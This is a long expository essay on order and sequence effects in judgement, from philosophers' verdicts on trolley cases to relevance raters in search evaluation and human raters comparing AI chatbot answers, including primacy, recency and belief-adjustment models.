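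The evidence is less clear when the measure is whether people rated the two cases alike. In one analysis, philosophers showed smaller order effects, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The published percentages imply that philosophers as a whole shifted by about 14 points, from roughly 39% to 53%, while the other academics shifted by about 25. If real, a difference of that size would matter, but it would also be odd, because the advantage would belong entirely to philosophers who do not specialise in ethics. Order may affect philosophers less on this measure, but it clearly still affects them.

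The effect on general principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Switch first, and 62% did after reading Push or Drop first. Unlike in 2012, however, participants answered different questions in between, half had instructions to reflect, and half saw Drop instead of Push. Among the 66 philosophers who took part under conditions close to the original ones and did not know the earlier research, endorsement was also nearly the same in both orders, but this group is too small to rule out a shift as large as the one in 2012.

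Which case the philosophers had seen, Drop or Push, did seem to affect their principles. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several was morally better than harming someone less directly, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Cases may therefore influence the principles people endorse afterwards, but the evidence that their order does so is weak.

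### Two hundred saved or six hundred dead

The same participants also faced a problem adapted from Kahneman's work with the psychologist Amos Tversky. An unusual disease threatens to kill 800 people, and participants must choose between two programs. In one version, Program A saves 200 people, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so 600 people die under Program A.

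On the first such problem they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people, and 79% when it was about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. The effect was not measurably smaller among philosophers who knew about such framing effects, or even among those who claimed expertise in them.

Everyone then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording. Their choices moved closer to an even split, as you would expect if some of them kept their earlier answer. Consistency is usually sensible, but here it let the first wording influence answers to the second problem.

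The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the framing effect could be rational. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", then Program A sounds better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second problem as much as the first, and that experts who knew what the puzzle meant should have shown a smaller effect.

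Other experts show this kind of failure too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed stronger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did. They also cite evidence that philosophers are unusually good at some other kinds of reasoning, such as simple maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. Skill at reasoning does not seem to make people resistant to framing.

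### The expertise defence

Philosophers care about these results because they use verdicts on cases as evidence. Thomson described a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. Most people think that this would be wrong, and many philosophers count their verdict against any theory that tells the surgeon to go ahead. From the early 2000s, researchers found that order, wording and other apparently irrelevant factors influenced such verdicts. At first they tested almost nobody but ordinary people, mostly students, which gave philosophers an obvious reply. It became known as the expertise defence, and it runs roughly as follows:

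1. The experiments show that irrelevant factors sway people without philosophical training.
2. Philosophy relies on the verdicts of trained philosophers.
3. Those factors sway trained philosophers much less.
4. The experiments therefore give no reason to distrust philosophers' use of cases.

Defenders of philosophers' expertise often argue that ordinary people's poor moral intuitions are no reason to doubt philosophers, just as their poor intuitions about mathematics or physics are no reason to doubt mathematicians or physicists. Rini discusses this analogy in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*.

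The claim that order affects laypeople's moral judgments is fairly secure for trolley cases. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, lists several studies in which people judged Switch less acceptable after reading a case like Push.

The philosophers Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen reject the claim that philosophy relies on intuitive verdicts about cases. They examined famous papers and found arguments about the cases instead of appeals to intuition. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, finds this persuasive. If Deutsch and Cappelen are right, an order effect on a quick rating is less of a problem for philosophy. However, the arguments could be rationalisations of verdicts that people had already reached. Horvath describes a 2017 experiment by Tomasz Wysocki in which arguments for and against a verdict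 had no significant effect on what participants thought of the case.

Most of the dispute is about whether irrelevant factors sway philosophers much less than other people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence needs philosophers' verdicts to be better than other people's, not just different. The 2015 data on trolley cases and the disease problem are strong evidence against this. Even if the trend towards smaller order effects is real, a shift of 14 points is too large to ignore.

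Horvath distinguishes two kinds of expertise that a defender of philosophers might have in mind, mastery and immunity. A master's verdicts are generally far better than a layperson's, even if irrelevant factors sometimes affect them. Someone with immunity resists those factors but may have no better judgement overall. In one experiment that Horvath cites, order affected how masters solved chess problems but did not affect grandmasters. An ordinary master still beats a typical club player almost every time, so an order effect alone does not make an expert's judgement worthless.

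Chess masters' wins are independent proof that they are better players, but philosophers have no equivalent proof for their verdicts. Horvath therefore checks whether philosophers' verdicts differ greatly from laypeople's, as we would expect if philosophers had mastery, and finds that they are mostly similar. This is weaker evidence than a record of wins and losses, since both groups could be right about the easier cases. Philosophers also lack the training that produces chess masters, because nobody tells them promptly and reliably whether a verdict was correct or whether order influenced it. They therefore fail the feedback condition that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition.

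### Why didn't the philosophers just remember their answers?

A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years could repeat an old opinion, so the order of cases should make no difference, even if that opinion was poor. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the 2012 result is therefore puzzling and that the explanation matters. Perhaps some participants exaggerated their qualifications or had never formed an opinion on these cases.

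Rini also notes that order changed the answers of only some philosophers. On the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the largest shift in 2012 was 42 percentage points for all philosophers and 34 for ethics specialists. These are net figures, so if some people moved in the opposite direction, order affected a larger share of them than that.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study answers part of this objection. They asked participants whether they were familiar with the cases and whether their opinions about them were stable, and the order effect was no smaller among those who said yes to either. People may still be bad at reporting whether their opinions are stable. If so, some philosophers' verdicts would be unaffected by order, but philosophers couldn't tell by introspection whether theirs were.

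Rini's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that philosophers' intuitions could be as unreliable as anyone's, but philosophers could still use them better by discarding the doubtful ones before building a theory. The philosopher John Rawls recommended something similar in 1951. He wanted theories to rest on "considered judgments", which a person holds with confidence and which stay the same over time. An online questionnaire collects first reactions as well as considered ones. The 2012 finding about principles seemed to show that philosophers did build on unreliable verdicts, but it failed to replicate. That leaves good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts, but not much that it affects their theories.

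Another way some philosophers defend moral intuition is to put more weight on judgements about what counts for or against an action than on judgements about whether it is right overall. Andow tested these narrower judgements on British participants recruited online. Whether the person acting was "you" or someone else made no detectable difference. In Switch, 77% agreed that saving five people counted in favour of acting, but only about 61% agreed when saving them meant pushing someone off a bridge. The five lives should count equally in both cases. Like the crowd workers who marked irrelevant answers as less factual, participants seem to have let their overall opinion affect their judgement of one part, though some may have misunderstood the question.

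### Which biases experts share

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a later experiment that compared ethicists with laypeople on five biases. In one scenario, called Focus, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl, standing on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the statement added that this would result in the five swimmers "being saved"; for the others, that it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

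| Scenario | What the researchers varied | Laypeople | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the statement mentioned the saving or the killing | Clear effect | No clear effect |
| Prospect | Whether a gamble was about lives saved or lives lost | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak effect | Weak effect |
| Decoy | Whether an extra option made another look better | Weak effect | Weak effect |
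| Perspective | Whether the person acting was "you" or someone else | No clear effect | No clear effect |

"Weak" here means that the effect was significant only by a more lenient test. Across all five scenarios, wording influenced both groups, and laypeople somewhat more, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

The preprint, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), reports that the ethicists were less biased on both Prospect and Focus. In the 2015 study, by contrast, philosophers' framing effects on similar problems were, if anything, slightly larger than other academics'. The advantage on Focus is also uncertain. In an online discussion, one of the researchers conceded that it would not survive a correction for testing five scenarios, but expected it to replicate.

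The Perspective result undermines some earlier evidence against the philosophers. Tobia and colleagues found that 36% of philosophers thought they would be obliged to kill one captive to save the others, while only 9% thought a man named Jim would be. Undergraduates were more likely to think Jim would be obliged than that they themselves would be. That experiment was small, with 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates, and the larger Perspective experiment found no such bias in either group.

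Horvath and Wiegmann think their results allow at most a piecemeal defence. Ethicists may resist some biases in some circumstances, but only experiments can show which. Their study can't show whether order affects verdicts, because everyone saw the five scenarios in the same sequence.

There is little evidence on order from other teams, and Horvath's survey of experiments on philosophers includes no exact independent replication of the Switch and Push comparison. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, 2020) comes closest. It presented a case like Push with either two options (pushing or doing nothing) or six. The extra options made pushing seem more acceptable, and ethicists were no less susceptible to this effect than laypeople. According to Horvath, ethicists' verdicts also depended on which version they saw first, while the corresponding difference among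 laypeople was not significant. This contrast does not show that ethicists are more susceptible to order, since a result can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another. But finding an order effect among ethicists again makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke of one questionnaire.

### Can an earlier case be a good reason?

All of this assumes that reading Push gives no good reason to judge Switch differently. But the change in verdict could come from learning rather than bias, since someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may realise that saving five lives does not justify every killing, and look at Switch more critically.

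The theory of rational belief gives a way to tell the two apart. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence, the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference to the final conclusion. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, notes that research on how people revise their beliefs over time has mostly tested this one implication. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim. One piece of evidence doubles the odds, and another divides them by four:

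$$1 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \;=\; 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The final odds are 1 to 2 in either order, but halfway through they are 2 to 1 or 1 to 4, depending on which piece of evidence came first. So even a perfectly rational person will give different answers partway through if the order changes.

In the trolley experiments, people who saw Switch first rated it before reading Push, and people who saw it second rated it after reading Push. Some of the difference could therefore be legitimate, because the second group may have learned something from Push. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) argues that critics of intuition have blurred the distinction between this kind of learning and an effect of order alone. It also warns against a general rule that sensitivity to order makes a judgement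 unreliable. Order also affects perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, so that rule would condemn too much. The relevant questions are how large the effect is and whether learning can explain it.

Learning poorly explains why the philosophers' verdicts changed with the order of cases. Most of them already knew the trolley problem, so they learned nothing new from reading Push, yet their verdicts moved as much as those of philosophers who said they did not know it. The reflection condition asked people to think of variants for themselves and did not shrink the effect, which is evidence against the idea that Push reminded the philosophers of a consideration they had overlooked.

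A wish to be consistent could explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates Push as bad and sees no relevant difference in Switch has a reason to rate Switch as bad too. Someone who approved of Switch first would have an equal reason to rate Push less harshly, but the ratings of Push hardly changed. Those people may have wanted to revise their rating of Switch instead, but the researchers did not ask them to rate it again.

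The cleanest test of whether the order effect is irrational would be to ask for verdicts only after participants have read both cases. Everyone would then have the same information, so any remaining effect of order couldn't be the result of having learned more. The questions about general principles came closest to this, because participants answered them at the end. Order changed philosophers' answers to those questions in 2012 but not in 2015. The order effect on verdicts is well established, but the best evidence that it is irrational in people new to the cases is missing.

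People who rate AI answers are often in the position of those newcomers. The rater who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases might read the hesitant answer about the Sun lighting half of the Moon, check the facts, and then give the confident shadow answer a 2. If the rater reads the shadow answer first, it gets a 5. The rater has learned something and has a good reason for the lower score, but a developer can't fairly compare that 2 with a score for another answer from someone who hadn't yet learned it.

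## How earlier items change the rating of later ones

An earlier answer can change a later score even if it teaches the rater nothing about the subject. Many experiments on such sequence effects come from research on search engines. To test a search engine, researchers pay people to read documents, often hundreds per query, and rate how relevant each one is. This is much like rating a chatbot's answers, because the rater compares each text with a request.

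### Rising and falling order

Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, gave people a query and 15 short descriptions of documents, sorted by relevance ratings from a previous study. Some participants saw the most relevant descriptions first, and others saw the least relevant first. The order influenced the scores participants gave.

*Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes the pattern as hedging. Raters avoided very high and very low scores for early documents, perhaps to save those scores for later ones. Someone who starts with the best of 15 documents doesn't know that nothing better is coming, so a document that deserves a 7 may get a 5. Raters who saw the documents from best to worst therefore tended to underrate the early ones.

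Hedging makes most sense on a scale with a top and a bottom, because a rater who has given a 7 out of 7 has no higher score left for a better document. Sakai and colleagues think the seven-point scale was probably the main reason for the hedging, and that raters choosing among only three labels have less to hold back for later documents.

Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, varied how many documents people judged. Order affected the scores for sets of 15, 30, 45 and 60 documents, but not for sets of 5 or 75. Huang and Wang suspected that judging 75 documents on paper had tired people out. If so, order stopped mattering only because the raters had stopped thinking about their scores. Like Eisenberg and Barry, they used a single query, so order might matter at different set sizes with another query.

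### Threshold priming

In those experiments, changing a document's position also changed which documents came before it. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) separated these two factors by varying only the earlier documents. It used three search topics with 48 documents each. The first 20 were of low, medium or high relevance, depending on the rater's group, and the remaining 28 were the same for everyone. The 82 participants rated one document at a time on a four-point scale and could not go back to change a score.

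People who had started with twenty poor documents in a row gave higher scores to the later ones. Scholer and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the opening documents seem to set how good a document must be before the rater calls it relevant. (Psychologists also use "priming" for different effects, such as a list of foods making people think of "soup" rather than "soap", and evidence about one kind is of little use in judging another.) The researchers concluded that raters can recalibrate once they see more varied documents. An ordinary rating session should produce a smaller effect, because twenty poor documents in a row is an extreme opening.

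Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, give an idea of how large such shifts can be. They mixed the same test documents into different sets. Some sets were made up of documents likely to be relevant, and others of random documents or documents whose relevance was uncertain. People called the test documents relevant 42% of the time in the first kind of set and 54% of the time in the others. A developer who used such labels to measure how much relevant material a system had found would get noticeably different results depending on which sets the labels came from.

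Scholer and colleagues also used an 18-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard. High scorers agreed with expert raters more than low scorers did, which suggests that the questionnaire could help select raters. But this doesn't show that high scorers resist threshold priming. They may agree with experts because they read more carefully, and their thresholds could still move with the opening documents.

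Language models can show the same effect when they grade several documents in one prompt, even though they can't get tired. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, put four or eight very good or useless passages before passages of middling relevance. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored the middling passages lower after very good passages than after useless ones. The larger Llama 2 model did the same with the shortest lists, but its scores moved slightly the other way with the longest lists. These models are old, so newer graders may behave differently.

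### The item just before

A threshold can build up over many items, but a single item can also affect the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing data from crowd workers. They predicted each score from the score that the same worker had given just before:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{noise}$$

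Here $Y_t$ is the worker's score for item $t$, and $G_t$ is the item's quality according to experts or the average of many workers. If workers judge each item on its own merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means scores move towards the previous score (assimilation), and a negative value means they move away from it.

The direction of the effect depended on the task. When workers scored machine translations from 0 to 100, reliable workers had a small positive $\beta_1$ of 0.03, so a good translation slightly raised the next score. In two yes/no tasks, $\beta_1$ was negative once Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave the same answer to everything. In one task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they decided which of two events came first. The negative values could come from contrast, or from the gambler's fallacy, in which someone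 who has just answered "yes" several times feels that a "no" is due.

In the translation data, sentences that came after a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than sentences that came after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them saw the sentences in the same order and so shared much of the error. Mathur and colleagues used a similar average as their measure of true quality in the equation, which probably made their estimate of $\beta_1$ too low.

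*Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) found that search raters also labeled the same document differently depending on the relevance of the one they had just judged. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is a contrast effect, whereas philosophers' ratings of the trolley cases showed assimilation, so researchers can't assume the direction of the effect in advance.

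### How a system can lose because of what came before it

Suppose three chatbots, Alder, Birch and Cedar, answer the same 100 science questions from children. On a five-point scale, Alder's answers deserve a 4.5, and Birch's and Cedar's deserve a 3. For every question, raters see Alder's answer first, then Birch's, then Cedar's, before moving to the next question. They score each answer separately but exaggerate its difference from the previous answer by a fifth, so they give Birch 3 + 0.2 × (3 − 4.5), or 2.7.

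| Chatbot | Deserved score | Deserved score of the answer before | Average rating in this order | Average rating in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.5 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Birch | 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Birch finishes 0.3 points behind Cedar although its answers are just as good. If each chatbot's scores had a standard deviation of 1, this difference would be significant in an ordinary statistical test (p ≈ 0.03). Hiring more raters would make the organisers more confident in the wrong result, because every rater reads Birch straight after Alder.

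If the organisers shuffle all 300 answers separately for each rater, the previous answer deserves a 3.5 on average, whichever chatbot wrote the next one. Birch and Cedar then both score 2.9 instead of the 3 they deserve. The raters are still biased, but the comparison between the two chatbots is fair.

With assimilation of the same strength, Birch would get 3.3 in the fixed order and appear better than Cedar. Organisers who don't know in which direction earlier items shift their raters' scores therefore can't correct those scores afterwards. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, for example, a system would have lost points when its outputs followed bad ones. Mathur and colleagues expected this to have little effect on the ranking of systems, because the systems appeared in random order. They were more concerned about people who use the scores of individual sentences to study errors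 or train automatic metrics.

### What happens over a session

Several causes can produce a sequence effect, and each should leave a different pattern over a session.

| Cause | What the rater does | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Exaggerates the difference from recent items | Scores drop after good items and rise after bad ones, at any point in the session |
| Assimilation | Starts from the last score and adjusts too little | Neighbouring scores are too similar, mostly while the scale is unfamiliar |
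| Shifting threshold | Adapts the standard to the general level so far | The effect is strongest after a one-sided opening and fades as items become more varied |
| Hedging | Saves extreme scores for later | Scores bunch in the middle at first and spread out later |
| Fatigue | Pays less attention | Late scores depend less on quality, and repeated items get different scores |
| Learning the task | Works out what to look for | Scores change early and then settle, and repeated items get the same score more often |

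Mathur and colleagues' translation data fit assimilation that weakens with practice. Among reliable workers, $\beta_1$ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence session to 0.015 in the last third. Among workers who failed the quality checks, it stayed at about 0.2 throughout. These workers may have left the slider near its last position because they weren't really reading, in which case practice would not have improved their ratings.

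Other results look more like fatigue. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) used duplicate documents in older search collections to check whether raters labeled the same document the same way twice. Inconsistency increased with time, which could mean either that raters were tired or that they were alert but their threshold had moved.

Learning and fatigue can also occur in the same session. Xu and Wang (2008) proposed that people learn about the topic as they read and eventually become less careful. In a reasonably long list, they found that the effect of a document's position followed a curve rather than a straight line. Comparing only the first half of a session with the second could miss such a pattern, because a rise and a fall can cancel out. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found several influences in a large search-labelling operation, including fatigue,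 anchoring, switching between tasks, the time of day and the day of the week.

A rater's standard can also change between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked whether a particular turn of phrase in research papers was annoying. One of them called 5.6% of the items from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so the rater doesn't seem to have gradually grown tired or irritated. The researchers had also hidden 80 repeated items among the rest. One rater gave the same label again for 61 of them and the other for 67. They changed their minds about what was annoying only a few times, in no clear direction.

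Distinguishing between these causes matters a lot for content moderation. Beck and colleagues (2024), cited in the Estonian study, found that order affected how people labelled hate speech and offensive language. Suppose raters mark fewer posts as hateful towards the end of a session. They may be tired and clicking "no" because it is easiest. They may have become so used to vile language that an ordinary insult no longer stands out. Or they may have come to understand a guideline that excludes ordinary insults, in which case the late labels are better. A break would help if raters are tired, and perhaps if they have become used to vile language, but if they now understand the guideline better, the organisers should ask them to redo their early labels.

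To separate these explanations, researchers need to do more than record each item's position. They need to repeat some items without telling raters, to see whether raters have become less consistent. They also need to randomly assign which items raters see first, as Scholer and colleagues did in 2013, to see whether the threshold depends on earlier items.

### Does random order help in practice?

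The organisers of search competitions have long disagreed about the order in which raters should see documents. TREC, the main American series, has traditionally hidden from raters which documents the competing systems ranked highly, so that the rankings do not influence them. Many tasks at NTCIR, its Japanese counterpart, instead start with the documents that most systems ranked highly. Their organisers hope that raters will quickly learn what a relevant document looks like, and so work faster and more consistently.

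Sakai and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They hired 24 computer science students to judge 32,375 pairs of a query and a document, covering 160 queries. Each pair got eight labels, four from students who saw the documents in random order and four from students who saw the popular ones first. The students didn't know that the researchers were comparing two orders. (The first published version of the study had a major bug, so only the corrected results count.)

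Showing students popular documents first brought few of the hoped-for benefits. Students took about 14.5 seconds per document in either order, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.433 with random order and 0.423 with popular documents first. Students who saw popular documents first may have found a highly relevant one sooner, but that saved no time overall.

The order did affect how systems ranked. Sakai and colleagues used each set of labels to rank 36 competing systems. By one common measure, two rankings based on random order disagreed on roughly 5% of the pairs of systems, and two based on popular-first order disagreed on 4%. A random-order ranking and a popular-first ranking disagreed on 8%. Disagreement was clearly larger between the two orders than within either one on three of the four measures used.

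Both groups of students gave similar total numbers of relevant and irrelevant labels, so order mainly changed which documents they labelled relevant. Students who saw popular documents first rated them more generously. Because both groups judged the same documents, this difference suggests that students overrated what they saw early, although the popular documents may also have been better. This overrating is the opposite of the hedging in Eisenberg and Barry's experiment. The three-label scale may explain the contrast, as may the students' ability to change earlier labels, though they changed only about six per query.

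These results support random order for comparing systems because starting with popular documents favours systems that find what everyone else finds, not because random order makes raters better. With popular documents first, a system that finds something good and unusual may lose out. The experiment cannot prove that the random-order ranking was right, because nobody knew the true relevance of the documents. However, the popular-first labels held up slightly better when the researchers simulated evaluating a new system whose documents the students had not judged.

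The researchers also seem to have shuffled the list only once for each query and given all four students the same order. Any error caused by that order would then have affected all four labels, as in the translation data, and would have averaged out only over many queries.

For a 2023 follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote the search topics and rated the documents themselves, then compared their labels with those of hired raters. They concluded that the hired raters' motivation and training may matter more than the order of the documents or whether the rater wrote the topic. They also reread documents that they had called irrelevant and the hired raters had called relevant, and decided that the hired raters had been right about almost half of them. Topic writers can therefore miss relevant documents even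 though they know exactly what the query means.

### When the surrounding texts improve

Sequence effects are a particular problem for AI evaluation because the texts surrounding an answer get better every year. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in *Are Experts Needed?* using counselling "reflections", in which a therapist briefly restates what the client has said. Nine laypeople and nine experts in motivational interviewing, a counselling method, read part of a real session and then judged a shuffled set of replies, one from the therapist and the rest from language models. For each reply, they said whether it was coherent and fitted the conversation.

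In the first round, the machine replies came mostly from GPT-2. At least three days later, the raters did a second round with replies from GPT-3, a much stronger model. The 15 therapists' replies were the same in both rounds.

| Replies called coherent | Therapists, among weaker models | Therapists, among GPT-3 replies | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 84% | 60% | 65% |
| Experts | 82% | 73% | 82% |

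Both groups became harsher towards the therapists, laypeople much more than experts. In one session, a teenager complains about their mother going through their things and says "it's my stuff". The therapist replies, with some stumbling, "it's your stuff". All three laypeople who judged this reply in the first round accepted it. In the second round, two of three called it parroting, including one who had accepted it before. GPT-3 had offered a smoother reply about the mother invading the teenager's privacy, which may have made the therapist's reply seem lazy. Experts were more tolerant of repetition, probably because restating the client's words is part of the method.

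Reiter (2023), who co-wrote the paper, concludes in the blog post *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* that seeing other texts strongly influences judgements, especially those of non-experts. This is plausible because someone who knows what a reflection is for has a standard that doesn't depend on the other replies. But the evidence that experts are more resistant is weak. Only the laypeople's drop was statistically significant, but as with the ethicists and laypeople, that doesn't show that the groups differ. Each group made only 45 judgements of the therapists' replies per round, and by a rough calculation, chance could easily produce the 15-point difference between the drops. Another reason for caution is that expertise gave the philosophers who judged trolley cases little or no protection against order effects.

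The stronger model, GPT-3, also always came second. Raters who grew stricter with practice would have rated the therapists lower in the second round regardless of which other replies they saw. Showing GPT-3 first to half the raters would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the surrounding replies.

The change, whatever its cause, makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. In the second round, laypeople rated GPT-3 at 65% and the therapists at 60%. A developer who used the therapists' first-round score of 84% as a fixed human benchmark would have concluded that GPT-3 was 19 points behind.

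## Whether the answer shown first has an advantage

Asking raters to compare two answers directly avoids having to match scores from different rounds, because the same person judges both together. But one answer still has to come first, either on the left of the screen or earlier in the reading. Psychologists call the advantage of coming first primacy and the advantage of coming later recency.

### Breaking ties and overturning preferences

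Suppose a rater must choose between two explanations of the Moon's phases that are equally correct and clear, and picks the one on the left. Order has only broken a tie, because the rater had no preference. Now suppose the explanation on the right is slightly clearer, so the rater would normally prefer it. If the rater picks the left one anyway, because they read it first and the right one then seemed repetitive, order has reversed a real preference.

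Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, point out that researchers studying people or language models rarely separate order effects that only break ties from those that lead to a worse choice. They consider tie-breaking relatively harmless, since neither option is worse. That is true of a single choice, but if ties go to the answer on the left, a chatbot whose answers always appear there would win every tie.

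They call a preference robust if it survives a change of order, and fragile if it is real but order can reverse it. The third possibility is indifference. To show why fragile preferences are easy to miss, they imagine a chooser who values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and who adds 0.2 to the value of whichever comes first. This chooser always takes the first option, as would an indifferent chooser who breaks ties by picking the first option.

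The preference for B becomes visible once the choices are a little noisy. If the value of the first option varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, the option shown first wins 62.5% of the time if it is A and 87.5% if it is B. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested three older language models by having them choose paint colours for a child's room. With almost no randomness, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time, which looked like tie-breaking. With more randomness, a significant preference between colours appeared in eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality, so order had been overriding a preference in those cases.

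### What showing both orders reveals

Researchers can't adjust how random human raters are, but raters' judgments vary enough on their own. The table gives invented results for three pairs of answers, with many raters seeing each order of each pair.

| Raters' preference | Choose A when A is first | Choose A when A is second | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for A | 91% | 89% | 90% |
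| Fragile preference for A | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| No preference, ties often go to the first answer | 65% | 35% | 50% |

If the organisers always showed A first, A would seem to win all three comparisons. When they use both orders, the difference between the two columns shows the effect of position, and the average shows whether any preference remains.

The group's figures don't fully show how individuals judge. The middle row could come from raters who all lean slightly towards A but can be swayed by order, or from a mix of 45% who firmly prefer A, 25% who firmly prefer B and 30% who always choose the first answer. To find out, the organisers could ask the same people to judge the pair again in the opposite order, after enough time for them to forget their first verdict.

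Researchers could also let raters decline to choose. If the first answer's advantage disappears among raters who state a preference, it probably came from raters breaking ties in its favor. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) offered listeners a "no preference" button when they compared two processed versions of a recording. This helped separate versions that sounded alike from versions that listeners really disagreed about. The button goes against an international standard for such tests, and researchers still debate its effects. For instance, a rater might use it to avoid a difficult decision.

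Equal scores are a poor substitute for asking annotators whether they prefer one answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human judgements for training chatbots, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale.

### Reading one answer after the other

Tie-breaking needs little explanation, but it is less obvious why order would overturn a preference. The best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It describes someone who takes in evidence piece by piece and adjusts their belief after each piece:

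$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ and $S_k$ are the person's belief in a claim before and after the new evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of the evidence, $s(x_k)$, runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). $R$ is the reference point the person compares the evidence with, and $w_k$ is the weight they give the evidence.

In the simplest version, $R$ is zero and the weight depends on the current belief, $S_{k-1}$. Evidence against the claim gets a weight of $S_{k-1}$, and evidence in favour gets $1 - S_{k-1}$. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast effect, in which evidence against a claim lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and evidence in favour raises it less.

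The model can apply to a rater who reads two long, good answers, A and B, in turn. The rater starts at 0.5 on the claim "A is better than B". Reading A is evidence for the claim, with a strength of 0.5, and reading B is equally strong evidence against it.

| Order | Belief after one answer | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| B, then A | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

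A reader who followed Bayes' rule would finish at 0.5 in either order, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. In the belief-adjustment model, the answer read last has the advantage. The gap between the final beliefs is much smaller when the evidence is weaker. With strengths of 0.2 instead of 0.5, they are 0.48 and 0.52.

Order makes no difference in the model when all the evidence points the same way. If A is good and B is bad, reading either one supports A. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, the belief in A ends at 0.8 in both orders. If both answers are bad, each one's faults count against it, and the faults of the second are fresher, so the rater should end up favouring the first. This prediction goes beyond the model's original use and would need testing on real raters.

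The effect of order also depends on when people judge. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency when people update their opinion after every piece of evidence. They predicted primacy when people read a few simple items and judge only at the end, because people anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest. Long or complicated items are hard to hold in mind, so people tend to update as they read, which leads to recency. In a long series, however, new items gradually lose their influence, which favours primacy.

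A rater who compares two one-line replies might therefore lean towards the first, while one who reads two 800-word answers might lean towards the second. Asking for a score after each answer should strengthen the lean towards the second. However, according to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, some studies of persuasion find that the first of two opinions matters more and others find that the last does, and it is not completely clear which factors are responsible.

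Experiments support the prediction that conflicting evidence produces recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that this effect grew as the pieces of evidence lay further apart, and that it persisted even after training designed to help participants understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the plane's route and its identification. The order of the clues influenced them even after they had practised with many examples.

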